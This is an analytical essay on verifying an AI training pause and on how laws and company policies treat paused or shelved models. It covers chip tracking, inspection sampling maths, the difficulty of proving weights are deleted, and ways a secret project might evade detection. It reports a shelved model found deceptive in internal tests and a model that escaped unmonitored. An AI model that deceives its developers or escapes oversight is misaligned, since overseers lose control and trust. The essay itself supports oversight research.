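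Estimates of breakout time also depend heavily on the end point. In the retraining example, 500,000 chips could remake the deleted model in about a month. Plan A estimates that cheats would need more than a decade because it measures the time to get from models everyone is allowed to use to an AI that could change the balance of power.

The estimate also covers only sneak-out. If 500,000 chips are 1.5 per cent of China's total, it would have about 33 million others, more or less in plain view. If it expelled the inspectors and used those, it would need less than two years instead of 14, by the same square-root rule. The United States would notice at once and could restart its own programme, but it would have far less time to respond than the decade that defenders of the plan tend to mention.

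### Objections to the estimate of a decade

In discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, critics worry most about better algorithms. The plan would make AI research public, so a secret project could read about every advance. If someone discovered a fundamentally more efficient way to train AI, half a million hidden chips might be plenty. One defender answered that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute, which would make such a discovery unlikely on modest hardware. The plan also includes measures to slow research on algorithms. Making research public was supposed to help, because companies gain less from discoveries they have to share, but a member of the project has reportedly accepted that the slowdown would depend mostly on regulators.

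The number of hidden chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is more than Plan A gives the secret project, and would be about a third of all China's compute at the time. Sellers' records are unreliable for tracing smuggled chips, which weakens the plan's main tracing method.

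The comparison is inconclusive. Smugglers hid these chips from American export officials, and many may now sit in ordinary Chinese data centres that a joint inspection would find. A participant in the discussion also estimated that chips last about five years, so most of those smuggled by 2025 would be failing around the time the agreement took effect. A secret project would need a steady supply of new chips from factories under inspection.

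Plan A could also make a successful cheat more dangerous, because it allows the legal economy to fill up with data centres and robots during the 2030s. A secret project that built the best model could try to seize some of these machines instead of building its own. The same critic argued that in a world without advanced chips or robots, cheats would have to build everything themselves, and others would probably notice. The AI Futures Project replied that a small secret project has more to gain in that world. After ten years, it might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be within a few years of automating AI research, while everyone else had lost the means to respond.

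## What inspectors could check during an AI pause

An estimate of how long a breakout would take helps a rival only if somebody notices the breakout in time to respond. Nuclear inspectors call this timely detection, and an AI pause would need some version of it. Inspectors should look for different things depending on whether the developer claims that no large training run is under way, that nobody is using a particular model, that no copy of its weights remains, or that research which would shorten a restart has stopped.

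Inspectors could get good evidence about training, because a large run occupies thousands of chips. They could rule out mass use of a banned model, but not use by a small team. Evidence about research would be patchy, and no inspection could prove that every copy of a file had been deleted.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with the hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because developers cannot build the strongest models without it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) divide verification into locating AI chips and then showing that those chips are not carrying out a large training run. They prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting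 better at spreading one training run over many sites.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on this kind of tracking. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Registration works best for new chips, because older ones may have changed hands several times and smugglers took some to China.

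The number of unregistered chips that matters depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s hard to hide because of its size and power use. They think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

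Inspectors also need to confirm that a registered chip is where its owner says it is. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares visits, which are effective but expensive, with video tours, which are cheaper but easier to fake. In a third method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of that computer. Scher and Thiergart warn that this method relies on a secret digital key inside the chip, and that chips need better protection against tampering before governments could trust the results.

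### Telling training from other work

Inspectors can most easily confirm that chips are switched off. They can measure the power supply and stay on site. But OpenAI kept serving customers during both of its training pauses in 2026, and most developers would want to do the same. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference).

Inspectors could look for large training runs by their power use, which stays high and steady for a long time. Climate simulations and some financial modelling show the same pattern, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so a test based on power could raise false alarms. No published study measures how often it would. Inspectors could get a finer measurement from the current flowing into each chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is an early attempt to use that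 current to check a chip's declared work.

Another approach limits what the chips can do. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could run models for customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think engineers could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

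Inspectors could also check how a site's chips have been used. The owner declares what each chip has been doing, and inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs to see whether they get the same results. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a banned run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of a month's chip time. The other 5 per cent is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10²³ calculations at 40 per cent utilisation. Inspectors could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁴ calculations within that month, but not one spread over two such months.

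Inspectors need the developer's data and code to re-run the jobs. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the data or code, which they call "a tall order".

Special hardware could make much of this automatic. A secure processor attached to an existing chip could record the chip's activity or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it. The processor would have to resist attacks by governments and protect the owner's secrets, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists both as unsolved problems. Building verification into the chip itself would take longer. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination with respect* says that even if engineers already knew how to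 do it, the earliest date would be 2028, when Nvidia expects to release its Feynman chips.

The table compares the methods. The times are rough estimates.

| Method | What it can detect | How soon | What a rival learns | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Missing or undeclared chips | At the next count | Number, type and location of chips | Yes for new chips, only partly for old ones |
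| Inspectors and cameras on site | Chips restarted, moved or rewired | Hours to days | Layout and size of the data centre | Yes, with the host's consent |
| Power measurement | Idle chips starting up | Minutes to hours | How busy the site is | Yes for idle chips, not reliably for telling training from other work |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Nothing by itself, but it hinders large runs | At once | The network's layout | Probably, after minor changes |
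| Work records and re-run samples | False declarations | Days to weeks | Possibly code, data and weights | Only in part, without a trusted data centre |
| Logging by the chip | A banned run | At the next inspection | Digital fingerprints of the weights | No |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret sites, copies and research | Unpredictable | Whatever the source knows | Yes |

Proposed AI agreements still rely mainly on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven use on-site inspectors, and only four use on-chip mechanisms.

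### Sampling chips to catch a run before it finishes

Inspectors could examine a sample of chips rather than every chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how large that sample would need to be. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip interrupts it at random moments, on average once every ten days, and records a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors choose registered chips at random and check them for tampering. For every fingerprint, the owner has to produce records of a permitted training run that would have led to those weights, so a single fingerprint from a banned run is enough to expose it.

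If each inspection has a chance *q* of exposing the run, the number needed for an overall chance *p* is:

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and secretly spreads a run of 10²⁵ calculations over a year. At full speed, the run occupies about 314 chips, so an inspector who picks a chip at random has a 0.314 per cent chance of picking one of them. That chip has a 95 per cent chance of having recorded at least one fingerprint in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance (*q*) of catching the run, and inspectors would need 771 inspections for a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

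Spread over a year, the 771 inspections come to about 64 a month, but the run might be complete before anyone found it. To catch it earlier, Shavit would lower the threshold for inspectors' attention. If developers have to declare any run above a quarter of the legal limit, an undeclared year-long run becomes incriminating after three months. Inspectors who fit all 771 inspections into the next three months, or 257 a month, have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run by its halfway mark.

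This works well against a slow project hidden among legitimate work, but is much less useful against a sudden restart, because all 100,000 chips at full speed could finish the same run in little more than a day. To catch a restart in time, inspectors would need continuous power measurements or people on site.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could check for training runs of this size if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number needed grows with the world's computing power. With the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A assumes for 2029, his formula gives about 1,500 inspectors, and lowering the limit to 10²⁴ calculations raises that to about 15,000. His method also needs security features that many chips sold by 2023 lacked, and he knew of no simple way to tell which chips were training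 AI.

### Whether anyone is using a model

A developer can easily show that customers have no access to a shelved model. To find out whether its own staff are using the model, inspectors would need access inside the company. Shavit suggests that his method of fingerprinting models could also identify a model while it is answering questions. Inspectors could then compare its fingerprint with that of the banned model, at least on the chips they monitor.

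Scher and Thiergart think a model's use is difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy. A model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Inspectors could still rule out the most worrying kind of use, in which a developer runs thousands of copies to do its research, since that takes a data centre. They could find out little about one copy running in a small office. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons to be even harder to verify, because governments would not want foreigners to examine the devices.

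### Why deletion is hard to prove

Inspectors can't account for model weights the way they account for nuclear material, by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it, because copying weights leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. Shavit notes that people could copy the weights of a banned model without being detected.

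Inspectors can watch a developer erase a file and examine the drive afterwards, which proves that one copy is gone. To check for other copies, they would have to search every drive that an employee, a backup system or a thief might have used, and finding nothing would still not prove that no copy remains. Inspectors faced the same difficulty with Syria's chemical weapons.

The best remedy is to keep the weights from spreading. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them inside one well-secured, closely monitored data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. These would record a fingerprint of all the data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. Limiting the rate of outgoing data would also help. At a million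 bits a second, a terabyte would take about three months to transfer, but the connection could still carry a great deal of text.

These measures protect models trained after monitoring begins. Copies of an earlier model may already exist elsewhere, especially if its developer published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept this in their draft treaty, which would let people keep running published models but forbid large amounts of further training on them. Whistleblowers may reveal a hidden copy, and control over chips makes it harder to run one on a large scale.

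### Whether research has stopped

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better training methods would otherwise force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters of chips.

Inspectors would interview researchers, follow changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is conceivable because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. Inspectors might still detect such work indirectly, since an unfamiliar technique in a declared training run would suggest that someone had done banned research.

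AI models can also do research, so the use of existing models is part of the same problem. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up progress toward superintelligence, but that is harder to say of the models of late 2026.

Whistleblowers are the most flexible source, because they can report a secret run, a hidden copy or banned research. They are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each participant has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and a project with five people has about a 5 per cent chance. The draft treaty would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families.

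### A draft treaty with limits on training

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposed treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause a catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and the halt could last for decades.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
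| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The last rule deals directly with paused training. A developer that had stopped a run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations halfway could legally complete only 0.04 per cent of what was left, so the checkpoint would be of little use unless the developer broke the treaty. The general limit is also strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025.

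Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

A country could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would decide by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

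Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could go on using permitted AI, although they acknowledge that destroying them would slow a breakout. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the other members could use that time to make sure the departing country did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate, so I would not count on the other members getting the whole year.

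### How much of this is ready

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop. However, Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own verification assessment describes core work on physical inspection, honest reporting, large-scale monitoring and protection against leaks as not started or not on track. In the scenario, the two countries go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The project's team is also very unsure about its modelling of secret projects, according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

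Both accounts could be right, since one to two years may be enough if governments fund a serious effort and far too short if they don't. Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought physical access could often replace the missing technology. If two governments agreed on a pause tomorrow, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, power meters and intelligence agencies. These would be adequate for checking a few large data centres with their chips switched off, but much less so if the same chips went on serving customers.

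### Objections about political will and secrecy

Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can show whether a government has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule. The United States might refuse to share its algorithms with China, and China might refuse a deal that preserved an American lead, however good the inspections were. The AI Futures Project's own estimates partly support his doubts. He reports that its members put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent.

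MIRI replies that policies often lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification can itself help bring about an agreement, and Harack argues that research now could reduce the costs and security worries that stand in the way. This is a good answer where governments hold back because they fear being cheated, but it doesn't help if they dislike the terms even when everyone complies.

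Inspections could also expose secrets. Friedman notes that each government would have to trust the other not to use its inspectors as spies, and in Gan's model the burden of monitoring can exceed the benefit of the pause. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a partial technical answer: equipment that would disclose only facts both sides had agreed on in advance. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form, and engineers could in principle build the system from parts already on sale.

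That would protect weights and customers' data more than it would hide the site from foreign visitors, because the system still needs guards and physical inspections. The draft treaty would let countries limit foreign access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Military data centres would be the obvious candidates, but rivals would also be most likely to suspect cheating there.

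False alarms could also damage an agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. It recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms, and agreeing on how much more the accused side must disclose at each stage of an investigation.

Friedman supports some cooperation, including advance notifications, controlled access to declared civilian data centres and more research on verification. MIRI would also begin with limited exchanges of information and joint tests of inspection methods. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Friedman would treat anything like Plan A as a distant possibility, while MIRI sees the early steps as preparation for a treaty it wants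 as soon as governments will accept one.

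## What present laws and company policies count

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier-model laws in California and New York require a developer to report that it has stopped a training run or plans to restart one. Most duties begin when a developer releases a model, though some cover training, stored weights or a company's own use of its models. Company policies have similar gaps.

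### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations in the retraining example would pass the threshold on its second day, and the developer would have known this when it planned the run. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before its release.

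Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, a model's regulated lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Any later development by the same company counts as part of the same model. The law firm Freshfields notes that developers must assess risks and protect the model against attackers throughout this lifecycle.

Article 2(8) of the Act seems to conflict with this. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. One possible reading that reconciles the two is that the duties cover training if the developer sells the model in the EU or intends to. A company that shelved a model for good might then have no duties for it, while one that had only postponed the release would have to keep complying. The Commission could not easily tell whether a company had shelved a model or postponed it.

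A recital of the Act also exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption would cover a shelved model that a developer uses to help build its next commercial one.

If OpenAI made its shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by training GPT-6 Astra further, the guidelines suggest that the two are one model, and OpenAI's duties for the released version would also cover the shelved one. If OpenAI trained it separately, the shelved model might fall outside the Act until OpenAI decides to sell it.

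### The EU code of practice

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

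The code comes closer than any other current rule to setting a condition for resuming work. Signatories may "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they find its risks acceptable. If they don't, they have to hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This would cover a company that had stopped a training run because of a dangerous test result. However, the company itself writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk.

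The code also asks signatories to run only lighter tests while a model is in training, at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of computing. They carry out the full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again if something material changes. The think tank CSET describes the full process as one for major deployment decisions. A restart after a pause of several weeks would not by itself require a full assessment.

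Reports to the Commission's AI Office follow the same pattern. A company must settle its general safety framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, but it can deliver the detailed report on the model on the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided it sends an interim version without delay. If a company doesn't release a model, the office may never receive a detailed report on it.

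Stored weights do count for security. Signatories must protect a model against theft until they publish its weights or the weights are "securely deleted". This is the clearest rule on possession in the code, because it applies whether or not anyone uses the model. It sensibly exempts models that are weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from them.

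Two smaller requirements concern what a company could soon have. Each signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and its report on a released model must outline how it plans to develop that model over the next six months. Together these give the AI Office a rough forecast, somewhat like a breakout estimate. But a company can revise its forecast at any time and doesn't have to stay below any level of readiness.

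According to the law firm BCLP, full enforcement of the Act begins on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Heavier duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

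A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, but a checkpoint from that run is not a "frontier model" until the training already done passes the threshold. A developer that paused early could therefore be subject to the law even though the paused model was not. If the developer in the retraining example stopped after one of its 72 days, the checkpoint would have been trained with about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, far too few to qualify. It would qualify after 15 days.

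SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so storing a model counts, at least in principle. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. This framework covers shelved models, but the law lets each developer choose the level of protection.

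A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count. A large developer must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders would not learn from them that a company was using a model it had publicly shelved.

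The developer's framework must also explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". This requirement would matter if OpenAI's researchers worked with GPT-6.1 every day, but if the model were only stored, just the security provisions would matter.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report GPT-6.1, which it never released, because the internal tests that exposed the model's deceptiveness may fall under this exemption and the behaviour may not have been serious enough.

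California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including when the developer fails to follow its published framework, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty. If a developer promised in its framework to get outside testing before resuming a paused run, the state could fine it for skipping the test. However, the developer could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

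Companies can also be careful about what they promise in these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Under this framework, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" (OpenAI, 2026). The word "may" would make this hard for a regulator to enforce. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its better-known safety policy is not necessarily the one California can enforce.

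### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for work such as training and testing. It also banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer could have violated it with a model it never offered to the public.

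Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act is much closer to California's SB 53 and relies on published frameworks instead of a ban, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It should therefore change little for a paused or shelved model whose developer already complies with SB 53.

### The executive order that counted weights

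From 2023 to 2025 the United States had a broader reporting rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" to train the most powerful models, "the ownership and possession of the model weights", and how they protected those weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

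The order also covered hardware. Companies had to disclose the location and total computing power of any tightly networked cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Since the rule applied to the cluster itself, a company could not avoid it by leaving the chips idle.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would include large training runs planned for the next six months. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about its planned August run, and about the weights of GPT-6.1 after it shelved the model. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on January 20, 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

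Even at its broadest, Biden's order only required companies to report information, so a company could restart a training run without meeting any safety condition as long as it reported the run. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies for national defence, and critics argued that Biden had stretched the law too far. Still, the order shows that a government can ask about weights and planned runs without first deciding which models are too dangerous to exist.

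### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic once counted possession of a model too. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could "deploy or store a model" only if the model was well short of a danger threshold or stronger safeguards were in place. If it could not secure a dangerous model even with temporary measures, it was supposed to delete the weights.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and amended it several times afterwards. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company promises to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That danger is real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep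 training.

Anthropic's main duty is now to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every released model, but it covers an unreleased one only if Anthropic is using it internally and finds that it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from misaligned behaviour or from automating research. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research without human involvement is automatically included. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed.

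This reporting duty does not cover a model that nobody runs, however capable it is, though Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on unreleased models and describes a review before internal use begins. These are useful checks on a model that the company withholds from customers but gives to its researchers.

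The policy promises a delay only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may also resume once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

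The pause could therefore end because a rival had caught up, even if Anthropic's own model was no safer. A rival's paused run could also release Anthropic from its promise to wait. If OpenAI had stopped a run that it could complete in a month, Anthropic could hardly claim to have clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can contain the risk and its own protections are weaker. It would then wait until its protections matched theirs. This is a more useful standard for resuming, although Anthropic would have to judge its competitors' protections from outside.

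Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. It did so shortly after its stock-market listing, postponing the initial training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted better protection for model weights and higher alignment standards before training began, and said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

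Anthropic had already activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish item based on a Financial Times report. The item doesn't make clear which part, and the postponement alone isn't enough to tell. If it was the threshold for automated research, the promises about delay could now apply.

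The policy may change again soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing proposals on the pace of AI development because policies that only stop dangerous releases may not be enough.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards against misuse ready before releasing a model with "High" capabilities. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Shelving a Critical model therefore doesn't end OpenAI's obligations under the framework, and resuming its training requires safeguards even if the company never intends to sell it.

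This rule mattered in practice when OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, had pointed out that OpenAI adopted the current version in April 2025 without working out the safeguards for Critical models. The framework told the company to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore had to write the conditions for continuing while it held a model that might need to meet them and had strong commercial reasons to continue.

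In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes this monitoring as "token-level", meaning that it follows a model's output one small piece of text at a time. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

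A model that reaches High capability needs protection against theft even if OpenAI doesn't release it, so the policy covers stored weights to some extent. According to the outside analysis, large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability probably also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. This conclusion is uncertain because even a careful reader had difficulty working out what the policy required.

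OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself, but not for deceptiveness. Deceptiveness was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The model probably still counts as Critical for hacking, since it is Astra's planned successor. If so, OpenAI would need safeguards to continue developing it. A deceptive model with weaker hacking skills might not trigger any fixed requirement.

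OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company's safeguards are sufficient, after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes recommendations. The framework also lets the company relax its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A competitor's conduct can also weaken Anthropic's restraint under its policy.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

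The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without protections. When a model reaches one, the company recommends protections against theft that match the danger. These protections can cover a stored model.

Before an external release, Google DeepMind reviews the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2025 version of its policy extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The policy gives much less guidance on smaller internal uses or on restarting a paused run, so anyone who wants to know whether Google could resume training after a safety failure would have to ask its managers.

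### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police".

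The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms don't limit how companies train, store or restart models. An external auditor could check whether a company had paused, but only if the company gave it that task and let it see the relevant records.

### The US–China dialogue after the November summit

Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed a few days earlier to hold a regular dialogue on AI. According to the White House, the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the announcement did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

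During a pause, a government could use the channel to explain that a sudden rise in a data centre's power use came from a customer's work, or to announce that a company was about to resume training. But neither government has promised to give such notice, and the published terms would not have required Washington to tell Beijing about OpenAI's October restart before the company announced it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from China's news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

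Bessent also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times. He is right about paused capabilities, because a commander can keep control of every weapon while a laboratory in the same country trains the strongest model it can. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. That could slow Chinese developers, but the restriction is unilateral and gives China no assurance about American training.

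Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At a regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. As things stood after the November meeting, neither the accord nor the dialogue restrained AI development, and the US government did not want them to.

China's domestic rules also leave this gap. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. A Chinese company could therefore keep a shelved model without being subject to them.

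### Four cases under the present rules

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code, sells other models in Europe and comes under California's law. Its shelved model is the simplest case, because the weights exist and must be protected. If staff also use the model, California's reporting duty applies, and company policies may require more.

Whether a stopped training run counts depends largely on how far it got. The EU and California both start from the amount of computing used, although a model may become dangerous before or after it reaches their thresholds. The code's test of acceptable risk applies to further development, but no authority has to approve a restart.

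Developers often keep a version of a model without refusal training, partly to measure what it can do. The EU code expects this and generally requires signatories to give some independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. A company can therefore keep this version lawfully, and evaluators need it to find dangers that refusals would hide. But anyone with access can use its dangerous abilities without a jailbreak, so how well the company controls access matters more than whether it has released the model.

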